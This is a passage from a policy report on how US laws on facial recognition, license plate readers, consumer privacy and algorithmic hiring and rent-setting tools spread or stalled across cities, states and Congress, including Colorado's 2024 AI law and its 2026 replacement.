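| Warrant, probable cause or court order | 4 | Maine, Massachusetts, Montana, Utah |
| Testing and accuracy standards | 2 | Colorado, Virginia |

Only Montana had all of the first four. Oregon and New Hampshire had a narrower rule, which barred facial recognition with police body cameras.

These laws are weaker versions of the city bans. Their most common safeguard, a rule against arrest on a match alone, is also one of the weakest, because the match can still be nearly all of the evidence and can influence what police collect next. In one case that Laperruque describes, a New York officer showed a witness a single photograph returned by the software and asked the witness to confirm it. The witness's answer would then count as separate evidence, even though the software had chosen the photograph.

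Detroit has stricter rules because of a lawsuit. Robert Williams, the first person known to have been jailed because of a facial recognition error, sued with the ACLU and won a settlement in 2024. Detroit police must now find other evidence before they put a matched person in a photo lineup. They must use a different photograph from the one the software returned, and they may not tell the witness about the match.

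New Jersey's rule also came through the courts. In *New Jersey v. Arteaga* (2023), an appeals court held that due process requires the state to tell defendants when police have used facial recognition. Without notice, a defendant cannot find out whether police searched with a blurred picture, edited it, or ignored other possible matches. Legislators were still deciding on wider limits in November 2026, when *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, 2026) reported that the sponsors of new bills wanted to find out how police use the technology before choosing restrictions.

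It is unclear how much the city bans contributed to the state laws. Massachusetts looks like a snowball effect. Boston, Northampton and Easthampton all passed bans, and the state then passed its own restriction, which Governor Charlie Baker signed after securing exceptions. But Montana and Utah, which in 2023 and 2024 became the first states to require a warrant, had none of the city bans described here.

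### Why a warrant rule can pass where a ban cannot

A warrant rule does little to limit what police most want from facial recognition. If a store camera records a robbery, detectives who want a warrant to identify the robber must show a judge *probable cause*, a reasonable basis for believing that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Laperruque argues that the recording itself provides probable cause because it shows the person committing the crime. Police can usually meet this requirement and run a search that a ban would have prevented.

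The same rule blocks the uses that civil liberties groups fear most, such as identifying everyone at a protest or everyone who enters a mosque, because police have no picture of a crime to show the judge. Each side can therefore get most of what it cares about. Montana and Utah also made exceptions for emergencies and for identifying missing or dead people, which removed some of the strongest objections. Both states have Republican legislatures, so the rule's appeal extended beyond the Democratic cities that had passed most of the bans.

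But the compromise has gaps. Montana lets police get a warrant to identify a witness to a serious crime, so they could use one assault at a large demonstration to justify identifying dozens of bystanders. Utah exempts searches at airports, courthouses, public schools, police buildings and critical infrastructure, which could allow crowds in those places to be scanned.

A warrant also doesn't make the software more accurate. In the robbery example, a judge who approves the search has decided that police have a good reason to look for the robber, but can't know whether the software will name the right person. Wrong matches were one of the main reasons cities passed bans, and a state with only a warrant rule leaves it to the police to deal with them.

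### How searches continued under the bans

Some of the bans turned out to be less complete than they looked. When The Markup reviewed 17 of them in early 2021, officials in six cities indicated that police could still get facial recognition results from someone else:

- Pittsburgh's ordinance does not apply to databases and technology that another government runs. Ricky Burgess, a council member who voted for it under protest, told colleagues, "This does not stop facial recognition."
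- Boston and Alameda, California, have similar wording. An Alameda official said the city could turn to the FBI during a crime spree, although it would not buy the software itself.
- Madison, Wisconsin, lets its officers use facial recognition that businesses provide.
- Easthampton, Massachusetts, accepts results from other police agencies but not from businesses.
- Northampton's police chief said the department could use both. Chad Marlow of the ACLU disagreed, because that city's law forbids police to spend any resources on facial recognition, including staff time.

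In 2020, San Francisco police sent other agencies a photograph of a shooting suspect and asked for help identifying the person. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local departments, ran the photograph through facial recognition software and sent back a name. The center's director said that the city's ban does not cover the center and that it runs such a search whenever it receives an identification request. City officials objected, and the police replied that several officers had recognized the suspect before the match arrived. The department then said it would not use such identifications in the future.

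Drafting can close part of this gap. The Tenth Amendment Center noted that Portland forbids its agencies to direct anyone else to use facial recognition for them. But San Francisco police had asked only for an identification, and another agency chose the method. Berkeley's exception for unsolicited evidence might well have let police use the result. A stricter rule would have to exclude the evidence itself. Even that would depend on police knowing where a tip came from, which Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts said is often difficult. In 2023, Anchorage took the opposite course by including exceptions in its ban for investigations involving several agencies.

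City bans cannot bind federal agents, because the Supremacy Clause keeps cities from regulating federal operations. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) now use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people by their faces. An ICE officer in San Francisco can therefore scan faces even though city officers may not. ICE does not let people opt out and keeps the data for 15 years, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group.

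### Federal bills that never passed

Members of Congress have tried since 2020 to restrict federal use of facial recognition. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal, with other Democrats, announced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act in June 2020 and introduced versions of it in 2021, 2023 and September 2026. None has become law. IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) describes the latest version, which would bar federal agencies from using software that identifies people by face, voice, gait or other permanent physical traits until Congress passed another law allowing it. The bill would also bar courts from admitting evidence that agencies obtained in violation of the act, and would let people sue if the government misused their data.

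The bill would also make certain federal grants to states and cities conditional on their adopting similar moratoriums, the method the Synar Amendment used for tobacco. This condition avoids the commandeering problem because a state can refuse the grant. The bill does not try to preempt states and cities, which could also pass their own laws on biometric technology.

Two narrower bills followed the growth of immigration enforcement. The ICE Out of Our Faces Act, from February 2026, would ban ICE and CBP from acquiring or using facial recognition and require them to delete the data they have collected (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, 2026). The other bill would suspend certain Department of Homeland Security surveillance contracts until auditors have examined them. It went to a House subcommittee in July 2026 (LegiScan,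 *DHS Surveillance Technology Moratorium Act of 2026*, 2026).

The listed sponsors of all these bills are Democrats, except Bernie Sanders, an independent. Most of the state laws that won support from both parties limited searches, while the federal sponsors have kept proposing a moratorium. A milder bill might have better prospects, but Congress has not passed one of those either. Because Congress has not acted, the city and state laws remain in place, and no general statute governs federal agents' use of facial recognition.

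### The newer campaign against license plate readers

Facial recognition bans had mostly stopped spreading when cities began to turn against another police technology, automated license plate readers. These photograph passing cars and record where and when each plate appeared. Many police departments get theirs from the company Flock Safety. Since 2021, 214 cities and counties have dropped Flock, 90 of them in August 2026, according to a count by the anti-surveillance group Secure Justice reported in TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026).

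San Diego's council approved a contract with Flock for license plate readers in 2023 and voted in June 2026 to continue it. In October, councilman Stephen Whitburn, who had supported the cameras, turned against them because residents feared they were helping immigration enforcement. Mayor Todd Gloria still defended them that month, saying that limits on plate readers would amount to "making life easier for criminals."

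On November 12, news broke that San Diego police had allegedly used the system to track one of their own officers and a civilian said to be involved with the officer. Another supporter on the council, Raul Campillo, switched sides, and the mayor promised not to use his veto. On November 16 the council voted 7 to 0 to end the program. This account comes from a report by KPBS, the local public broadcaster, which PANA republished as *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026).

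San Diego's surveillance ordinance made a quick reversal easier because it requires the council to review each technology every year. After the news, the council president moved the review up from December. The annual review gave opponents a regular chance to end the surveillance, whereas California's sunset had worked against restriction because the body-camera ban would expire unless legislators acted.

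The crime argument also had less force here than in 2022, because the police were now accused of abuse. *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026) reports similar scandals elsewhere. In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted an officer on 100 felony charges over misuse of Flock data, according to the governor's office. In Los Angeles, an audit found that over two months, police had investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen.

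Republican governors have also restricted license plate readers. In August 2026, Greg Abbott, who signed the Texas law that overrode Denton's fracking ban, stopped state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. Three days later, Florida's transportation department barred all plate readers from state highways, after Governor Ron DeSantis had attacked them as an invasion of privacy. El Paso and several Florida sheriffs then ended their own contracts, so in these two states some of the influence ran from the state to local governments.

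Most of these decisions are easier to make than a ban, and easier to undo. A city that cancels a contract does not need to define a technology or write exceptions, and can often act with a single vote. But unless it also passes an ordinance, a later council can sign with Flock again or hire a competitor. The Los Angeles police announced in July 2026 that they would not renew their Flock contract because of a dispute over who owned the data, and by September they were still negotiating a new one.

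## Consumer privacy: state laws that spread without a federal law

Consumer privacy laws restrict companies, many of which do business in every state and lobby in most of them, whereas the facial recognition bans mostly restricted governments. Congress has passed privacy laws for particular kinds of data, such as credit reports and video rentals, but no general one, so the states have written their own. Every state eventually adopted a version of California's 2002 law on data breaches, but hardly any let people sue over biometric data, as Illinois did in a 2008 law. After California passed a broad privacy law in 2018, more than 20 other states passed one too, but nearly all followed a milder model that Virginia enacted first.

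### Breach notification reaches every state

In April 2002, hackers broke into a California payroll database with information on about 265,000 state employees, including legislators. The employees did not hear about it for weeks. That year California passed the country's first data breach notification law, according to *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026), a letter to Congress from the California Privacy Protection Agency. Since July 2003, companies have had to tell Californians when an intruder has probably obtained certain unencrypted data about them, such as a name together with a Social Security number.

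The duty was narrow because it applied only after a breach and didn't limit what data a company could collect. To find the Californians affected, a national company had to work out whose records the intruder had taken, which was already most of the work of notifying everyone else.

In February 2005, ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal records, told about 35,000 Californians that criminals posing as legitimate customers had obtained their data. After officials in other states protested, it notified about 110,000 people there. The breach showed those states that their residents lacked a protection Californians had. At least 20 more states passed breach notification laws by the end of that year, and Alabama became the last state to do so in March 2018.

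States that copied California's breach notification rule were requiring something that large companies already did for Californians and would find awkward to refuse anyone else. Legislators could also see the law working, because people received the notification letters. Many states let a company skip notification if it decided that the breach was unlikely to harm anyone, but every state kept the basic duty to notify. Congress debated breach bills for years without passing a general one.

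### Illinois lets people sue

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. Before collecting this data, a company must explain in writing how it will use the data and how long it will keep it, and must get written consent. The company may not sell the data. Government agencies are exempt, so the law does not limit police use of facial recognition. Legislators acted after Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, went bankrupt, leaving it unclear who would end up with the prints.

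People can sue for $1,000 per violation if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or broke the law on purpose, or for their actual losses if those are higher. Few people sued before 2015. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), it held that an employer that scans a worker's fingerprint without proper consent breaks the law again with every scan. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. The court replied that judges could award less and suggested that the legislature look at the problem.

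In August 2024 the legislature amended the law so that repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation. Suppose a company has 100 workers who clock in and out with a fingerprint on 250 days a year, and it never asked for their consent. Its maximum liability for one year would be:

| | Counting every scan | After the 2024 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 × 2 × 250 = 50,000 | 100 |
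| If negligent ($1,000 each) | $50 million | $100,000 |
| If reckless or intentional ($5,000 each) | $250 million | $500,000 |

Sending the fingerprints to an outside payroll firm without consent is a separate violation, which could double the later figures. Federal trial judges then disagreed about whether the amendment also limited damages for scans made before it passed.

Large companies still face large claims under the one-violation rule. In 2022 a jury found that BNSF Railway had recklessly or intentionally broken the law 45,600 times, once for each truck driver whose fingerprints it had collected. At $5,000 per violation, the damages came to $228 million. The judge threw out the award because the law leaves damages to the court's discretion, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

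Texas and Washington also have biometric privacy laws, but only their attorneys general can enforce them. The Illinois cases help explain why few states allow private suits. The defendants included restaurants, trucking firms and nursing homes as well as technology companies, so a legislator elsewhere who proposed the same rule could expect opposition from local employers. Illinois passed its law before most of those employers used fingerprint time clocks, and before anyone had seen how large the damages could be.

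Enforcement by state officials can cost companies as much as private suits. In 2024, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over facial recognition on Facebook, more than twice the $650 million it had paid to settle a similar class action in Illinois. But state enforcement depends on an attorney general choosing to bring a case. Private suits can proceed without one, and they can change what a company does outside the state. To settle an Illinois suit brought by the ACLU, Clearview AI agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies nationwide.

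### A ballot measure forces California's hand

The California Consumer Privacy Act began with Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer who spent about $3 million on a privacy measure for the November 2018 ballot. The measure would have let consumers sue over any violation. Google, Facebook, AT&T, Verizon and Comcast each gave $200,000 to the campaign against it.

Mactaggart offered to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed an acceptable law by June 28, the last day for removing it from the ballot. Technology companies disliked the bill but feared the measure more, partly because California legislators cannot freely amend a law that voters have passed. The legislature approved the bill unanimously on the deadline, about a week after its text appeared. Consumers gained rights to see and delete their data and to stop its sale, but could sue only over certain data breaches.

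The act also barred cities and counties from making their own rules on how businesses collect and sell consumers' personal information. This clause took effect in September 2018, more than a year before consumers could use their new rights. The legislature said it wanted to prevent confusion from conflicting local laws. San Francisco could still ban facial recognition the next year because its ordinance restricts city departments. A California city would find it harder to copy Portland's ban on facial recognition in shops, because shops are businesses and a face scan is personal information under the act.

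In 2020, Mactaggart went back to the ballot with Proposition 24, which strengthened the act and created the California Privacy Protection Agency to enforce it. More than 9.3 million people voted for it. The proposition lets the legislature amend the law only in ways that further its purpose of protecting privacy, so it is much harder for legislators to quietly weaken the law, as Virginia's did with facial recognition.

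### Virginia's version becomes the model

Nineteen states passed comprehensive privacy laws between June 2018 and June 2024, according to *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (Francis, 2025). No state passed one in 2025. Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont passed theirs in 2026, bringing the total to 23, according to *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026), written in November for a technology trade group. The law blog Byte Back (2026) counts 24 because it includes Florida, whose main privacy law applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue and certain lines of business, such as app stores or smart speakers.

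California started this wave, but its law was not the one that spread. In May 2026, when the total was 22, BSA's *2026 Models of State Privacy Legislation* (2026), from a software trade group, found that 21 of the laws shared the same basic structure. Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round of federal privacy*, traces that structure to the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that never passed in Washington State. Virginia became the first to enact a version of it in 2021. The main differences from California's law, as it stands since Proposition 24, are these:

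| | California | Virginia (as passed in 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Attorney general and a privacy agency that also writes regulations | Attorney general only |
| Time to fix a violation before penalties | At the regulator's discretion | Always 30 days |
| Opt-outs | Sale of data and sharing it for targeted advertising | Sale, targeted advertising, and profiling for important decisions |
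| One browser setting to opt out everywhere | Businesses must honor it | Not required |
| Private suits | Only after certain data breaches | None |
| Employees' data | Covered | Exempt |

The California and Virginia laws differ less on private suits than their reputations suggest. Virginia is stricter about sensitive data, such as health information, because it requires companies to get consent before processing it, while California generally lets them process it until the consumer objects. The larger difference is in enforcement. California has an agency devoted solely to privacy, which by April 2026 had brought nearly a dozen cases against data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct dealings with. In Virginia, a company that breaks the law can avoid a penalty by correcting the problem within 30 days of a warning.

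States also copied each other's wording unusually closely. Kerry notes that the state privacy laws use much of the same language even where their substance varies, while Kim's study of state AI bills found only limited reuse of text from one state to another.

### Industry's part in the drafting

In *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald*, Fitzgerald (2026) gave a House subcommittee EPIC's explanation for the similarity. Technology companies helped draft the Washington bill in 2019. After it failed, a lobbyist encouraged a Virginia legislator to introduce a similar one, and industry groups then promoted Virginia's law in other states. The account of Virginia is based on a 2021 Reuters investigation of Amazon's lobbying. Fitzgerald also quoted Whitney Westerfield, a Republican state senator in Kentucky who had proposed a stronger bill. Westerfield said that the state's chamber of commerce, informed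 by companies such as Amazon and AT&T, had demanded that his bill not advance.

*Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, cites the same pattern as evidence of bipartisan agreement, since states led by both parties chose similar rules. Both explanations can be true. Legislators in Kentucky and Connecticut may well have liked a law that gave voters new rights at a modest cost to business. But Westerfield's experience suggests that companies worked to keep stronger options from being considered. EPIC opposes these laws and has an interest in blaming lobbyists for them, so a Republican sponsor's testimony is more persuasive than EPIC's judgment.

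It is harder to know what the states would have done without this lobbying. Some might have passed stronger laws and others none. Washington's legislature repeatedly deadlocked over whether to let people sue, and the state still has no comprehensive privacy law, although in 2023 it passed a health data law that people can enforce in court. Vermont's governor vetoed a comprehensive bill in 2024 and said one of his main reasons was that it let people sue. Vermont's 2026 law is in a group that largely follows the common framework, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026).

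### The copies get stricter

Several states have since strengthened their laws. Much of the change concerns *data minimization*, a limit on how much data a company may collect. Under most of the Virginia-style laws, a company may collect what is reasonably necessary for any purpose it has disclosed. A flashlight app could therefore collect its users' locations if its privacy policy mentioned advertising. Connecticut's attorney general called this rule an "exploitable standard" in an enforcement report that Fitzgerald cites.

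Maryland's 2024 law instead limits a company to collecting the data it reasonably needs to provide the product or service the customer asked for, so the flashlight app would have no reason to collect its users' locations. Maryland also bans the sale of sensitive data. Fitzgerald testified that the state based its collection limit on language from a federal bill that had died two years earlier. McCann and colleagues found the same kind of influence in tobacco policy, where debate in Congress could encourage state laws even when no federal law followed.

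The browser opt-out has spread further. Twelve states, including Texas and Nebraska, now require companies to honor a browser signal that opts a person out of the sale of their data on every website they visit. The California Privacy Protection Agency says more than 100 million people have this right. As with breach notices, companies had already built what the rule required by the time most states adopted it, so it was easy to extend the rule to more states.

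Delaware's amendments take effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*, the law will apply to companies that handle the data of 10,000 consumers, down from 35,000, and companies will have to investigate the third parties to which they disclose data, which no other state requires. Even Virginia now bans the sale of some sensitive data. States can thus strengthen a weaker copy of a law later, unless a higher level of government prevents them from changing it.

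### 2022: a bill that passed committee 53 to 2

Kerry, who has followed the federal debate since 2018, describes preemption and private lawsuits as its "endgame" issues, which depend on political choices after negotiators have settled everything else. Companies and most Republicans want one national rule, which most Democrats and privacy groups will accept only in return for strong protections and some right to sue. Two federal bills tried to make this trade.

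The American Data Privacy and Protection Act came closest to becoming a comprehensive federal privacy law. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2 on July 20, 2022. The bill would have limited data collection much as Maryland later did, banned discriminatory uses of personal data, and allowed private suits in limited circumstances. In exchange, it would have preempted most of the states' comprehensive privacy laws. It would have preserved breach notification laws, the Illinois biometric law, and Californians' right to sue over breaches, and it would have let California's privacy agency enforce the federal rules.

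Despite these exceptions, California's leaders objected that the bill would replace their state's law and prevent them from strengthening it. Both votes against the bill in committee came from California Democrats, and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, declined to bring it to a floor vote. A coalition of 48 groups, including civil rights and consumer organizations, had urged Pelosi to let the bill proceed, and Kerry reports that some influential California representatives were ready to support it.

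Pelosi's decision ended the bill's chances in the House, but the bill would have faced trouble in the Senate too. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had not joined the other three committee leaders who negotiated it.

### 2024: the compromise falls apart

Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who now chaired the House committee, proposed a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, in April 2024. It too would have preempted comprehensive state privacy laws, with a list of exceptions. It would have overridden the Illinois biometric law but allowed people there to claim similar damages under the federal act.

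This time most of the decisive opposition came from Republicans. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate committee, opposed private suits, and House Republican leaders signaled that they would not take up the bill. Some Republicans also objected to its civil rights provision. McMorris Rodgers removed that provision to win them over, but the bill lost the support of Democrats and many advocacy groups as a result. The House committee was due to vote on June 27, 2024, but never did.

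### 2025 and 2026: a ceiling close to the weakest state laws

In February 2025, House Republicans set up a working group on privacy and asked for public comments, but did not produce a comprehensive bill that year. Congress passed two narrow laws, one against sharing intimate images without consent and one limiting the sale of data about mortgage applicants. They were the only two of 49 federal privacy proposals that had become law by September 2026, according to Cedar Republican's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026*, an article by a compliance company.

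Representative John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced the working group's bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. Its drafters started from the text that industry had promoted in the states instead of the earlier federal bills. Kerry calls the result a composite of the state laws and "maybe not the lowest common denominator but close to it." The bill allows no private suits, does not require companies to honor browser opt-outs, and gives a company 45 days to fix any violation before officials can act.

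The preemption clause is much broader than in 2022 or 2024, covering any state law that "relates to" the bill's provisions. EPIC reads this to include every comprehensive state privacy law, the breach notification laws of all 50 states, and the biometric laws of Illinois and Texas. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, gave a similar list at a June hearing covered in Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* welcomes the wording because courts would take it to mean that Congress wanted a single set of rules.

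Opponents have a reason to describe the clause as broadly as possible, and courts might read it more narrowly, as the Second Circuit did with the word "concerning" in the gas appliance law. But the Supreme Court has called "related to" clauses "deliberately expansive," and a state could spend years finding out whether the clause preempts its law.

The bill's effect on privacy would depend on where a person lives. Residents of about half the states, including Georgia and Pennsylvania, would gain rights to see, correct and delete their data. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the subcommittee, emphasized this at the hearing. Californians would keep those rights but lose the browser signal and the state's new deletion tool. More than 280,000 people used that tool in its first few months to make every registered data broker erase their records. A federal law that set only minimum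 standards would give Georgians the new rights without taking any from Californians, but companies would still have to follow the stricter state laws.

Fitzgerald argued that federal floors have worked well elsewhere, because federal laws on credit reports, video rentals and drivers' records all let states go further and no wave of state laws followed. This is slightly oversimplified, since the credit reporting law bars state rules on some subjects, and Congress chose a ceiling when it overrode state spam laws in 2003. But for critics such as EPIC and Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, the decisive question was how strong the federal rules would be. EPIC had accepted broad preemption in the 2022 and 2024 bills because it thought they were mostly stronger than state law, and Weiser was willing to support a preemptive federal law if it was at least as protective as Colorado's.

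The bill has also met some Republican resistance. At the hearing, Kat Cammack of Florida wanted companies to get permission before sharing people's data, whereas the bill lets them share most of it until someone objects. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) listed the bill as still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee at the end of August. The U.S. Congress' *Consumer Data Privacy and Security Act of 2026* (2026) is a separate Senate bill introduced in March. Senator Jerry Moran's 2021 bill of the same name would have preempted state privacy laws and allowed no private suits. Any privacy bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire.

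Delay has made preemption harder because more states now have laws to defend. In 2022, California was the main one, whereas members of Congress from 23 states would now have to explain to constituents why they were losing theirs. But delay has also made a federal law easier to draft, because the state laws are similar and sponsors can borrow text that companies already follow. That similarity also makes the current situation tolerable for many companies, since one compliance program can cover most of what the states require. They would still prefer a single federal rule, but they have less reason to accept a law that allows private lawsuits to get it.

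## Algorithms in hiring and rent setting: copied, delayed and repealed

Privacy laws mostly limit how companies collect and sell data, while newer rules limit how they use it in software that ranks job applicants, screens borrowers or sets rents. In 2021 New York City became the first place to require bias audits of hiring software, and no state appears to have copied that requirement. Colorado passed a much broader law on discriminatory algorithms in 2024 and replaced it in 2026, before it took effect. After San Francisco banned rent-setting software in 2024, half a dozen cities passed similar bans, and New York State and California passed their own laws within about fifteen months.

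### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or sorts job candidates and that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit online and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. After two delays, the city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

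The audit compares groups by race and sex, using a number called the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

The city's rules include an example of a tool that screens résumés, set out in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). These are some of its figures:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Compared with | Impact ratio |
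|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | Men (48%) | 0.979 |
| Black applicants | 390 | 170 | 44% | White applicants (52%) | 0.84 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | White men (52.2%) | 0.789 |

As a rule of thumb, federal regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of *disparate impact*, which means that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. In the example, only Native American women fall below 0.8, and there were so few of them that selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate.

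The law does not require an employer to act on a low ratio. The city's guide to the law, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms this but notes that other laws still prohibit discrimination. An employer that posts a bad audit therefore gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit without gaining any legal protection.

### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

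In the fall of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits the way a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that the students found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law, since some may not have used hiring software and others may have decided that the law did not cover the way they used it. The rules cover a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A company that gives a tool's score 60% of the weight and the interview 40% clearly needs an audit, but a company that uses the same tool with those weights reversed may not. An applicant cannot tell the two companies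 apart. The study calls this situation "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

The researchers wrote to the employers, and 26 replied, of which 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. Some of the law's supporters may have wanted that result, but there would be no public record of it.

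Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Employers had a financial reason not to post audits, because a discrimination suit can cost far more than the highest fine for a single continuing violation, which is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

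Enforcement depended on complaints, and *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints as of its publication. The state comptroller later found that the complaint system barely worked. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had found one problem in the audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department agreed to most of the recommended changes.

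States have since regulated hiring software in other ways. A 2024 Illinois law forbids employers to use AI with discriminatory effects and requires them to tell workers about it, but does not require audits. Connecticut now makes employers disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) lists this rule among the first of its kind.

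One reason the audits did not spread may be that, unlike smoking bans, they gave other governments little to learn from. New York's law has produced so little information that researchers cannot tell whether it reduces discrimination. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) now orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI systems used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, schooling, insurance, health care, legal services and government services. It would have gone further than New York City's requirement that employers measure bias. Both the companies that built these systems (developers) and those that used them (deployers) would have had to take reasonable care to prevent *algorithmic discrimination*, which included unintended disparate impact. Deployers would also have had to run risk management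 programs, assess each system's likely effects and review each system every year.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 despite "reservations," according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The law was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators failed to amend it in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that August they agreed only to delay it until June 30, 2026.

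Polis then set up a working group of business and consumer representatives, which proposed a replacement in March 2026. StateScoop (2026) reported that nobody had introduced a bill based on it by late April, and the session was due to end in mid-May.

### The lawsuit by xAI and the Justice Department

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. The National Law Review (2026) lists four constitutional claims. The main one was that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to change their models' outputs to suit the state's views. xAI also argued that the law violated due process and equal protection and burdened interstate commerce too heavily.

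The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). An executive order of December 2025 had set up a task force for such cases. The department relied on equal protection alone. The Justice Department (2026) objected that the law made companies prevent unintentional disparate impact, and that it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. It argued that a company could even out results between groups only by treating people differently because of race or sex.

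No court has ruled on these claims. Weiser promised not to enforce the law until the legislature had finished its session and his office had written any rules that followed. All three parties asked the court to pause the case. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that on April 27 a magistrate judge barred Colorado from penalizing violations until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order by the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) also refers to "any legislation that may replace or amend" the 2024 law.

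### The replacement

Legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on May 1. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the record in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It covers the same kinds of decision, apart from those about legal services, but drops the hardest duties:

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
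| Preventing discrimination | New duty on developers and deployers | No new duty; existing discrimination laws still apply |
| Risk programs and impact assessments | Required | Not required; companies keep records for three years |
| Before a decision | Notice that the company uses AI | Notice that the company uses automated technology |
| After an unfavorable decision | Explanation, correction of data, appeal to a person | The same, with the explanation due within 30 days and human review only where "commercially reasonable" |
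| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem (until 2030) |

The result is a weaker version of Colorado's earlier law, but it is stronger than New York City's in one respect. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a company must comply whenever the software's output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. This would cover both employers in the earlier example, including the one that counts the score for only 40%. Rejected applicants will also learn what part the software played, and can request a review by a trained person with the power to change the decision.

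The attorney general may have little capacity to check compliance. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, enough to fund two-fifths of one position. New York City's experience suggests that a law enforced this lightly could be widely ignored. Colorado's law, like New York City's, also doesn't let residents sue under it themselves.

The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the xAI case could delay it. In October Mills reported that the suit was still pending and enforcement still suspended. The Justice Department has little left to challenge, since the new law omits both the duty to prevent disparate impact and the exemption for diversity. xAI could still argue that the required notices and explanations are compelled speech.

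Both sides are also still fighting over the details. Weiser's draft rules keep the January date, with only a statement that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations." In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the final rules appear. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

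### Who brought down the 2024 law?

Technology companies warned that the law would drive firms out of Colorado, a concern that Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) describes as widespread in the industry. The governor shared some of their doubts from the day he signed the law. The companies' opposition and the governor's doubts explain the 2025 delay, which came months before the executive order and the lawsuit.

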